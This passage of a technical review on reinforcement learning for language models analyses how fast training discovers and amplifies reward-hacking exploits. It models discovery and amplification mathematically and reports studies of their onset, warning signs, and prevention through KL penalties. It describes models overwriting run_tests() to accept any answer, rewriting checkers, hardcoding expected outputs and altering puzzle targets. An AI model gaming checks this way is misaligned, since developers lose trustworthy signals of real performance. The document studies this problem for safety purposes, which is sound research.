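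Wu and colleagues also work out what an ideal version of training would do to a single problem. Let $q(y)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$, and $R(y)$ its reward. With a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to $q$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto q(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. This multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\beta}$. A success rate of 0.1% becomes about 50% if $e^{\beta}$ is 1,000, while a rate of exactly zero stays at zero. Every correct answer gains by the same factor, so the trained model can never do worse than the starting model at any number of attempts.

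Real runs did worse than this ideal. The theorem assumes that training can take every possible answer into account and adjust the model's answers to each problem separately. A real run learns only from the answers it samples, and all problems share the same weights.

### What prolonged training gained and lost

ProRL is a recipe for keeping RLVR productive over long runs. It modifies GRPO by skipping problems on which all rollouts succeed or all fail, setting separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a probability, and adding a KL penalty. It also periodically resets the reference model, the fixed copy from which the penalty measures distance, to the current policy. The penalty then no longer pulls the model back towards its original behaviour.

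*Scaling Up RL* (2025) started from the same small model as ProRL, with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it for about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. Between successive runs, the researchers added data, adjusted settings and reset the training dynamics when necessary, so the results reflect these interventions as well as the length of training.

Wu and colleagues compared two ProRL models with their starting model on about 3,400 problems, usually with thousands of attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model had never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. The results of the first ProRL model on individual types of puzzle show how much they varied:

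| Puzzle | One attempt: start → ProRL | Many attempts: start → ProRL | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring 20-point graphs | 0% → 88% | 90% → 100% | 4,096 |
| Dice | 0% → 18% | 100% → 100% | 8,192 |
| Boxnet | 2% → 10% | 35% → 49% | 16,384 |
| Counting legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% | 1,024 |
| Family relationships | 14% → 84% | 100% → 88% | 1,024 |

Graph colouring is the strongest evidence for long training. The starting model almost never solved these puzzles in one attempt, and the trained model solved most of them. But the starting model could solve 90% of them given 4,096 attempts, so training made rare successes common rather than producing new ones. In the last two rows, by contrast, the trained model is far more reliable on average but has lost some of its rarer successes.

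Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gains. The starting model may have been able to do each step but rarely have combined them all correctly. It may also have solved some puzzles but written the answers in a form the checker rejected. The team corrected for many formatting errors before scoring, which should reduce the second effect but may not remove it.

They also tracked a different run for 300 steps, during which the share of Olympiad problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, the share rose slightly at some points but finished lower than it started. A longer run can therefore lose a solution that a shorter one had found.

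### How rare solutions disappear

A toy model shows how this loss can happen. Suppose a model gives a common correct answer with probability 10%, a rare correct answer with probability 0.1%, and a wrong answer otherwise. Each of these three outcomes has one adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. A group of 16 rollouts usually includes the common answer but almost never the rare one.

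GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the score of an answer that does not appear in the group stays the same. At first, the rare answer becomes more likely, because training lowers the scores of wrong answers and some of the probability they lose goes to it. Its probability reaches about 0.17% when the common answer reaches 50%. The common answer then takes probability from it, and the rare answer falls to about 0.03% by the time the common answer reaches 99%. At that point, most groups contain only correct answers and have no effect, so nothing restores the rare answer.

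In this toy setting, the model still solves the problem, so pass@k does not fall. Pass@k falls when what the model learns on one problem carries over to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers even on problems the model had not yet solved, where variety is most useful. The paper argues that if the problems did not affect one another, ordinary reinforcement learning would never do worse than repeated sampling from the starting model.

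Researchers measure variety by *entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. Entropy is zero when the model always chooses the same option. *Entropy collapse* is a sharp fall in entropy during training. It can limit performance, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts in a group gets no training signal from that group.

But low entropy explains only part of the shortfall. Yue and colleagues made the trained models sample more randomly until their entropy matched that of the starting models. The trained models then solved slightly more problems when given many attempts, but the starting models still solved more. Sampling more randomly evidently does not restore all the approaches a trained model has lost.

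Keeping token entropy high during training is not enough to keep a model's solutions varied. In ProRL, the average entropy of each token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model varied its wording or its steps more, yet reached the same answers more often. Some of that concentration is improvement when problems have a single correct answer, but a developer who monitors only token entropy could miss a narrowing of the solutions that the model tries.

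### A success rate that rose from zero to nearly 100%

The strongest evidence against the sceptical view comes from DELTA, a collection of programming problems built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the collection. Its main group of problems adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in pre-training.

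In the HAS family of puzzles, a factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. In one failed attempt, the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion weights), built a factory that rejected the robot at the first colour that did not match, so it could find the sequence only at the start of the tape. After a mismatch, a correct factory has to go back to an earlier stage of the match and keep reading.

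The starting model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 similar puzzles with three reward schedules:

- **Binary reward**, which pays only for a factory that passes every test. Training stagnated because no group contained a success to learn from.
- **Partial credit**, which pays for the share of tests passed. The reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of attempts fully correct.
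- **Partial credit followed by binary reward.** After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, so the 450-step plateau took about 346,000 rollouts, or roughly 470 attempts per training puzzle. At the team's reported speed of 1,000 steps in about three days on 16 GPUs, the plateau lasted about a day and a third, so a run stopped after one day would have shown almost no progress.

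Training longer with binary reward alone would not have been enough. While every attempt fails, binary reward leaves the weights unchanged, and these runs had no KL penalty that could move them. Every step then samples from the same policy, so a longer run adds more attempts, each no more likely to succeed than the first. Partial credit changed the policy enough for complete solutions to start appearing, and binary reward could then reinforce them.

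We can't tell from the initial test how long that lucky success would have taken. The 12,800 failures are consistent with an average success rate as high as 0.023%, which would give a success about once every six training steps. They are also consistent with a rate of one in a billion, which would mean waiting more than a million steps. The stagnant run suggests that the true rate was well below 0.023%, but a very long delay would have looked the same as prevention.

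Training with partial credit may have stalled because it also rewards factories that are far from correct. If half the test tapes lack the sequence, a factory that rejects every robot passes half the tests. Improving that factory one test at a time might not produce one that passes them all. Binary reward avoids this problem if the model already succeeds occasionally.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", but unlike in classical grokking, even success on the training problems comes late. They saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS and with the 4-billion-parameter model on two other kinds of problem.

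One model lost a solution after learning it. In a run on REGEX, a family of puzzles about matching patterns on the tape, the success rate rose sharply and levelled off, then collapsed as training continued. Sun and colleagues recommend stabilising the run or stopping it early once the model has learned the solution.

The models learned more than memorised answers, but their learning had limits. In another experiment, the team trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. It succeeded 60–70% of the time on several combinations of features that appeared only separately in training, but almost never on scenes that needed a different idea, such as those with perfectly repeating paths.

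DELTA contradicts the claim that RLVR only makes existing successes more reliable, at least for the numbers of attempts that Sun and colleagues tested. It is compatible with Wu and colleagues' weaker argument, since the starting model must have given correct factories some tiny probability. The conditions were also unusually favourable because all 742 puzzles call for much the same technique, so a success on one helps with the others. If such puzzles made up only 1% of a mixed training set, and the other problems did not help, the same plateau would take about 35 million rollouts.

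### What turns a stall into a delay

Rewarding partial progress has the clearest evidence of helping, but it works only if that progress leads towards a full solution. On PREPEND, a harder family of problems in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a correct factory. The game's machines can add colours only at the end of the tape, so a factory that does most of the job may be hard to find.

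Easier problems can play the same role if they teach the right skill. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. The model almost fully mastered HAS after training on REGEX, but its success rate stayed low after COMPR, in which the factory compares binary numbers. REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns, so the model could reuse what it had learned.

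Sun and colleagues found two methods that each made the jump come earlier. The first, replay, added up to three earlier successful attempts to the new group when a puzzle came up again. The second showed the model which tests it had failed and let it continue, but made training less stable. Neither method appeared to speed up the final climb, probably because both trained the model on text that its current policy had not generated. Replay also can't help until a run has produced at least one success.

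More rollouts per problem make a first success more likely, but each step then covers fewer problems if the total number of rollouts stays the same. Yue and colleagues increased the number per problem from 8 to 32, which slightly raised the share of problems the trained model solved when given many attempts. The starting model still solved more, but the team could run only 220 steps with 32 rollouts, so this is weak evidence about a long run with hundreds of rollouts per problem.

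The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, but the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was much lower. ProRL, which combines a KL penalty with resets, made some rare solutions common. *Scaling Up RL* used a coefficient a tenth the size of Yue and colleagues'. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the resets, and Wu and colleagues say that identifying which part of a recipe helps would require changing one part at a time.

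Supervised training on worked solutions avoids the sampling problem because the model doesn't have to find the solutions itself. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger one solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts they tested. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same mathematics dataset, one on worked solutions and the other with a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem on Minerva, the starting model solved 63.2% of problems, the supervised version 66.9%, and the GRPO version 55.2%. With a single attempt, the GRPO version solved 40.8% and the supervised version 36.0%.

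## How long does reinforcement learning take to adopt a rare exploit?

The DELTA model failed for hundreds of steps before correct factories became common. A rare exploit has to pass through the same two stages. In *discovery*, the policy first produces the exploit by chance. In *amplification*, reward raises its probability until it becomes the usual behaviour. A short calculation shows how the length of each stage depends on the exploit's baseline rate, and published training runs show where the calculation is inaccurate.

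### Discovery and amplification

If the exploit appears in a fraction $p$ of rollouts and each training step draws $N$ rollouts, the first instance turns up on average after about

$$\frac{1}{pN}$$

steps. With 256 rollouts per step, this is about four steps for a rate of 0.1% and about 3,900 for a rate of one in a million. The formula assumes that the rate stays fixed during the wait. Training on the intended task can change it, as partial credit did in DELTA.

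How long reinforcement learning takes to amplify a rare exploit depends on the update rule. The earlier toy policy picks the exploit with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and receives a reward of 1 when it does and 0 otherwise.

As before, plain policy gradient moves $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. A small change $d\theta$ therefore takes a time of $d\theta/(p(1-p))$, which equals $(e^{-\theta}+2+e^{\theta})\,d\theta$. Adding this up from the starting probability $p_0$ to $p = 1/2$ gives

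$$t = \frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \frac{1}{p_0}.$$

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for this policy. Now $\theta$ moves at the rate $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the same sum gives

$$t = 2\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}} - \sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}\right) \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{p_0}}.$$

The *natural gradient* divides the gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how much a small change in $\theta$ changes the policy's probabilities. For this policy the Fisher information is also $p(1-p)$, so $\theta$ rises at a constant rate of 1 and

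$$t = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \ln\frac{1}{p_0}.$$

| Starting rate | Plain policy gradient | Rewards divided by standard deviation | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 200 | 9.2 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,027 | 2,000 | 13.8 |

The learning rate determines how many steps make up a unit of time, so the times are useful mainly for comparisons within a column. An exploit that is 10,000 times rarer takes about 10,000 times as long to adopt under the first rule, 100 times under the second and three times under the third.

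*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the second rule differently, by showing that GRPO with binary rewards maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. But this result holds only when groups are large enough to estimate $p$ well. In a group of 16, a single instance of the exploit gets an advantage of about 3.9 whether the exploit's probability was 1% or one in a million. The time to adopt a very rare exploit therefore still grows as $1/p_0$, and dividing by the standard deviation shortens it only by a constant factor. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts that factor at nearly three for groups of eight and up to ten for groups of 64 to 128.

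In this very rare range, a single formula covers both stages. Suppose each rewarded instance raises $\theta$ by a fixed amount $\delta$, which multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{\delta}$. The wait for each further instance is then shorter by the same factor, and the waits add up to

$$\frac{1}{p_0N}\left(1+e^{-\delta}+e^{-2\delta}+\dots\right) = \frac{1}{p_0N\,(1-e^{-\delta})}.$$

The first term in the bracket is the time discovery takes, and the rest is the time amplification takes. If $\delta = 0.05$, the total is about 20 times as long as discovery alone. The exploit's rate takes half of that total to double, so an exploit that started at 0.1% would be at only 0.2% halfway through.

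A policy with more than two actions can take much longer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, one of which starts at 94% probability. When the best action started at 5% and the remaining one at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the wrong action and took more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. If honest improvement also raises the reward, a policy could similarly move towards that first and adopt an exploit only later.

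Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, attribute such delays partly to updates from poor actions, which can strengthen the dominant action and at first make the best one less likely. They weight each update by how surprising the action was as well as by its advantage. In simple settings, the time the policy takes to leave the dominant action then grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. A method like this that helps a model find rare correct answers would probably also help it find rare exploits sooner.

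### Planted words

Prime Intellect planted an exploit to measure how onset depends on the baseline rate. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. The last three columns below show each formula's predictions with its time scale set to match the result for "midnight".

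| Word | Baseline rate | Measured onset | $\ln(1/p)$ | $1/\sqrt{p}$ | $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 33 | 56 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 41 | 83 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 | 58 | 165 |

The two most common words fit the logarithm. The three rarer ones took longer than both the logarithm and the square-root formula predict, but "ocean" and "copper" took less time than the $1/p$ formula predicts. This is roughly what one would expect if small groups slow the exploit's growth at low rates.

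In Prime Intellect's figures, each doubling of the baseline rate saved about twelve steps between 0.31% and 1.56%, but about three between 1.56% and 7.81%. The effect is therefore larger at low rates, although Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening below 1% because the search for a first instance takes most of the time. That search also doesn't explain the slow cases if the baseline rates are right, since a word with a rate of 0.16% should turn up after about five steps.

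However, the baseline rates may be far from the true rates. All of them are multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single occurrence in 640 stories. One occurrence is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.87%, and at 0.004%, discovery alone would take about 200 steps. The ranking of the three rarest words may also be wrong.

Besides rarity, the words differed in how much the model's stories changed to include them. The model could fit "copper" into its usual stories, in phrases such as "copper key". For "Tuesday", it moved to a different kind of story, and nine other words that the researchers tracked changed in frequency by more than five percentage points, with "iron" rising by 20. "Tuesday" may have been slow partly because the rest of the story had to change with it.

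Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that training can amplify an exploit however low its baseline rate. The evidence for this is thin. The rarest word, "Tuesday", appeared in 47.7% of stories by the end of its run, just short of onset though still rising. Each run had only 12,800 rollouts, so a one-in-a-million exploit would almost certainly never have appeared. Adding a word to a story also takes no skill, unlike most exploits that developers worry about. Prime Intellect sells training, and its post launched a programme of free training runs for people who study reward hacking, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result. The runs do show that a baseline rate of a few tenths of a percent doesn't prevent amplification when the exploit is this easy.

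### Task difficulty

Prime Intellect also varied how hard it was to earn the honest part of the reward. The model had to write about the benefits of exercise under rules such as no commas and exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of the score for following the rules and a hidden score for the planted word, "silver".

| How the rules counted | Honest reward during training | Onset |
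|---|---|---|
| Every rule had to hold | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule was enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the honest reward was either out of reach or already at its maximum. In both cases, nearly all rollouts in a group earn the same honest reward, so only the planted word makes their total rewards differ. Suppose the word adds 0.3 to the reward of one rollout in a group of 16. If the honest rewards are all equal, that rollout's advantage under GRPO is 3.9. If the honest rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, its advantage averages only about 0.9.

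A rule can speed up the adoption of an exploit it forbids. When Prime Intellect banned every word containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the model hacked more. The ban made the honest reward harder to improve, because so many ordinary words contain a "v", but left the reward for "silver" unchanged. Prime Intellect also told the model not to write about metals. The exploit's onset came at step 41 with this message and at step 64 without it. A model with three billion weights showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

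Prime Intellect gives one onset for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide a better test, with ten runs per condition and a more realistic exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer, and the model can earn full reward by writing its own version that accepts any answer.

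In Wong and colleagues' experiments, all of the unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking on problems that the model could solve 20% of the time at the start. On an easier set, with a starting success rate of 49%, 60% of the runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This agrees with Prime Intellect's finding for tasks that are too hard. The trend might reverse on a set so easy that the model could solve nearly all of it from the start, but Wong and colleagues did not test one.

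The team then extended the runs on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easier problems had only delayed the exploit. Hacking rates on the test problems barely changed, and the models that had not adopted the exploit by step 400 still had not by step 800. This is hard to explain with a formula in which every rewarded exploit eventually takes over. A much longer delay remains possible, and the team did not extend any other runs.

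### Why the baseline rate is a poor clock

In an earlier benchmark with the same loophole, Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests, or tried to, in only 0.09% of responses before training. With 256 rollouts per step, the first instance should have appeared after about four steps. The exploit's frequency rose sharply after 80 to 100 steps, so discovery evidently took up only a small part of that time. The combined formula gives about 89 steps if each rewarded instance raises the log-odds by 0.05, a plausible value but chosen to fit the result.

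*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured onset in 325 runs to find out how predictable it is. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, 33 training recipes and two loopholes. One was the test-overwriting loophole. In the other, the model saw a few example tests and received full reward for passing them, so it could write a program that returned the expected outputs without solving the problem.

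Some policies that hacked fairly often before training took much longer to reach onset than policies that hardly hacked at all. Even with the same starting policy, the time to onset varied substantially with the learning rate, the number of rollouts per problem and the order of the problems.

One reason is that some behaviours carry over to new problems better than others. In the second environment, many of the starting model's programs that passed the examples were ordinary attempts with mistakes. Far fewer had the expected outputs written into them, but this rarer behaviour eventually dominated training. Reinforcing an honest mistake on one problem presumably does little to help the model pass the next, whereas copying the expected outputs works on any problem.

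Deng and colleagues built this spread into a simulator. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes from those probabilities and uses the outcomes to update them. A hack on one problem can also raise the probability of hacking on others. The team estimated the size of these effects from a few real runs. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the larger model, with an average error of 11.3%.

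For comparison, they predicted each recipe's median onset from five real runs of that recipe and checked it against five other runs, which gave an error of 23.5%. Onset therefore varies considerably by chance between runs of the same recipe, and Prime Intellect's difference between 47 and 51 steps could easily be noise.

With more rollouts per problem, onset came at an earlier training step, as the two-stage calculation predicts. But a step with 64 rollouts per problem generates four times as much text as one with 16, so an earlier onset does not necessarily mean that the exploit needed fewer rollouts in total.

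The team then used the simulator to pick four promising orders for presenting the problems. In real training, they compared these with a random order, one that began with easy problems, one that began with the most hackable problems, and one that ended with them. With the four chosen orders, onset came 96.6% later on average, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. All runs used the same problems and starting policy, so the baseline rate could not have caused the difference.

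When training started with easy problems, the exploit emerged earlier than under many of the alternatives. This need not contradict Wong and colleagues' result, because they made the whole training set easier, whereas Deng and colleagues only moved the hard problems to the end. The model rarely answers those hard problems correctly, so few correct solutions compete with an exploit for reward.

The 96.6% figure does not show whether any order prevented the exploit, because Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset for any run that never reached onset. The true delay in such a run could be longer than recorded, or infinite. On one recipe with a lower learning rate, both the simulator and the five real runs predicted the median with an error of exactly zero, probably because the typical run never reached onset.

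When the grader is a language model, the time a model takes to adopt an exploit also depends on the exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted different biases in graders that score answers against a list of criteria. Models began exploiting some biases much sooner than others, and the paper links this to how closely each bias was tied to the task.

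### Models that hardly hack

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from inserting a certain string in a comment to altering the test inputs. The team trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights and tried different exploits, settings and numbers of turns. Unless the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, they learned to hack very slowly, if at all. The team's measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of its rise came from honest attempts with mistakes that weak tests missed.

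The variety of exploits may be the reason. Each kind worked on only about 29 problems on average, so succeeding with one helped little on other problems unless the model learned a general tendency to look for loopholes. In Wong and colleagues' environment, the same trick worked on every problem.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. The team fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, so Qwen could find the exploits but hadn't acquired much of a habit of using them. The fine-tuning was supervised, so this is only indirect evidence about why reinforcement learning was slow.

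*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a simpler environment, where some hacked and others did not. The task is to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzle is in one file, and the program that checks the answer is in another. A model can cheat by rewriting the checker or changing the puzzle, and cheating earns the same reward as a correct answer.

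Eight models went straight into reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. These were all the solutions that passed the checker, and about 1.2% of them (roughly 190) were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being told to cheat.

The fine-tuned models still hardly ever cheated before reinforcement learning. Several then adopted the exploit within 100 steps, and one eventually cheated on 96% of problems. When the team removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. A few examples had evidently changed the models in a way the low initial cheating rate did not reveal. Under the $1/p$ formula, raising the rate from one in a million to one in a thousand shortens the wait a thousandfold,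 but a few hundred samples would probably contain no cheating at either rate.

The examples also determined which exploit the model adopted. The fine-tuned model with the 96% rate almost always rewrote the checker. A smaller model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone instead changed the puzzle's target to match an answer it could already reach.

Even with the examples, Llama 3.1 8B did not hack, and the hacking rates of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B stayed below 20%. To test whether the share of cheating examples mattered, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama 3.2 3B now ended at a hacking rate of about 80% with all three shares, though the rate rose earlier when the share was larger. The other two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, levelled off at a lower rate when only 5% of the solutions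 were cheats.

Llama 3.2 3B apparently resisted hacking at first because cheats made up too small a share of its examples, not because there were too few of them. About 190 cheats among 15,600 solutions led to little hacking, but 100 among 2,000 were enough to make the model hack. Varying the share between 5% and 20% changed only how long the model took to start. In the Qwen2.5 models, the starting point appears to have affected the outcome of training as well as the delay. The experiment does not show whether the six models that resisted without fine-tuning would have cheated in a longer run. Their reward from honest solutions kept rising, which reduced the advantage of an exploit that earned no more reward than an honest solution.

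### Changes before the exploit is common

For most of the time before a model adopts an exploit, it uses the exploit too rarely to stand out. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looked for earlier signs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that could be tricked in three known ways. At regular intervals, they showed the model the same solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might get past the tests. Two other language models scored the answers.

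The model's score for judging correctness passed the team's threshold at about step 27. Its score for predicting what the tests would accept passed at step 47, and its score for reasoning about exploits passed at step 103. Sustained hacking, which the team defined as hacking in at least 25% of rollouts at two checks in a row, began only at step 164.

A score combining all three abilities helped predict later hacking. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, those with high scores had an average hacking rate of 37% 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. But by step 103 the model may already have earned reward for occasional exploits, so its better reasoning about them could be an effect of amplification rather than its cause. Either way, the score is useful as a warning because it rises while the exploit is still uncommon.

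After hacking had become common, Beigi and colleagues switched to a complete set of tests for 80 steps. The hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, while the combined score hardly changed. When they brought back the incomplete tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164. They take this as a sign that the model had stopped hacking but kept the ability to do it.

A simpler explanation for the rebound may be that hacking started from 3%, a much higher rate than in most untrained models. Under the square-root formula, if a policy that starts at 3% reaches 25% in 22 steps, one that starts at 0.09% needs about 164. Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite tests at that 0.09% rate before training, although Beigi and colleagues used a different model and different exploits. Under either explanation, after a developer closes a loophole and hacking becomes rare, reopening it is riskier than the low rate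 would imply.

Complicated exploits may also take longer to appear than simple ones. In a separate study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some exploits and tracked how often it used others. The training was supervised, so the model did not have to discover anything by chance. At the first checkpoint, it used an exploit in about 0.03% of attempts. Four exploit types did not appear until checkpoint 25. They were generally more complicated, though the team says the pattern is not clear-cut.

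| Checkpoint | All exploit types | The four late types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 76 | 35% | 33% |
| 228 | 61% | 44% |

The late types had nearly caught up by checkpoint 76, so complexity had only delayed them. Each zero comes from about 4,000 attempts, so the true rate could be up to about 0.08%. In reinforcement learning, the same gap could matter much more, because an exploit that the policy doesn't sample gets no reward.

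EleutherAI had hoped to estimate the rates of rare exploits before any appeared. The team began the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text on its own. At the first checkpoint, this method gave an overall rate of three in a billion, about 100,000 times too low. Its estimates became roughly accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly.

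The method failed because most early exploits did not begin with a plan to cheat. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of successful exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The first instances seem to have been accidents in otherwise ordinary attempts. If models also discover exploits by accident in reinforcement learning, a developer who searches only for deliberate cheating will underestimate the baseline rate and so overestimate how long the exploit will take to spread.

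## What can stop reinforcement learning from ever adopting an exploit?

Some runs in the last section ended without the exploit but might have adopted it with more training. Training can also prevent a policy from ever adopting an exploit. This happens if training converges to a policy that rarely uses the exploit, or if the policy stops sampling the exploit before reward has made it common.

### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

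A KL penalty, which holds the policy close to a reference model, can keep an exploit rare for good. Suppose the reference model uses an exploit with probability $p$, the exploit earns $\Delta$ more reward than honest behaviour, and the penalty has weight $\beta$. A policy that uses the exploit with probability $x$ then gains

$$x\Delta - \beta\left[x\ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}\right]$$

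over one that never leaves honest behaviour's reward and pays no penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of $x$:

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

This is the same formula as in Wu and colleagues' ideal version of training, except that a larger $\beta$ now means a stronger penalty. The exploit remains a minority of rollouts if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} < \ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

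For an exploit with a starting probability of one in a billion, the right-hand side is 20.7. If $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exploit's final odds are about 0.00002, or one rollout in 45,000. At $\beta = 0.05$ they are about 0.49, or one rollout in three, and at $\beta = 0.04$ the policy uses the exploit in almost 99% of rollouts. Like a ridge penalty, the KL penalty determines where training ends, so a longer run does not change these figures.

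The penalties in recent reasoning research are much weaker than this. Yue and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001. With $\Delta = 1$, this coefficient keeps an exploit in the minority only if the exploit's starting probability is below about $10^{-434}$, so it offers no protection in practice.

A weak penalty can still hold back an exploit whose reward is only slightly higher than that of honest solutions. If honest solutions earn 0.99 and the exploit earns 1, $\Delta$ is 0.01, and a coefficient of 0.001 has the same effect as 0.1 did above. GRPO's usual scaling removes this protection because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When nothing else varies within a group, a gap of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a gap of 1.

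Resetting the reference model, as ProRL does, also undoes the protection, because each reset allows the odds to grow by another factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the one-in-a-billion exploit grows as follows if training converges fully between resets:

| Converged periods | Odds of the exploit | Share of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.0000001% |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
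| 2 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 3 | 10,700 | 99.99% |

After $n$ periods, the odds are the same as after a single period with a penalty of $\beta/n$. A fixed reference can therefore prevent an exploit that regular resets would only delay. Real periods may stop well short of convergence, in which case the odds grow less with each reset. The table's figures also depend on the policy finding the exploit. At 256 rollouts per step, a one-in-a-billion exploit takes about 3.9 million steps to appear once.

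### Rewards with no ceiling

The threshold depends on $\Delta$ being bounded. A checker that gives a reward of 0 or 1 bounds it, but a *reward model*, a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer, may occasionally give an absurdly high score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what a KL penalty can do about such errors. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error.

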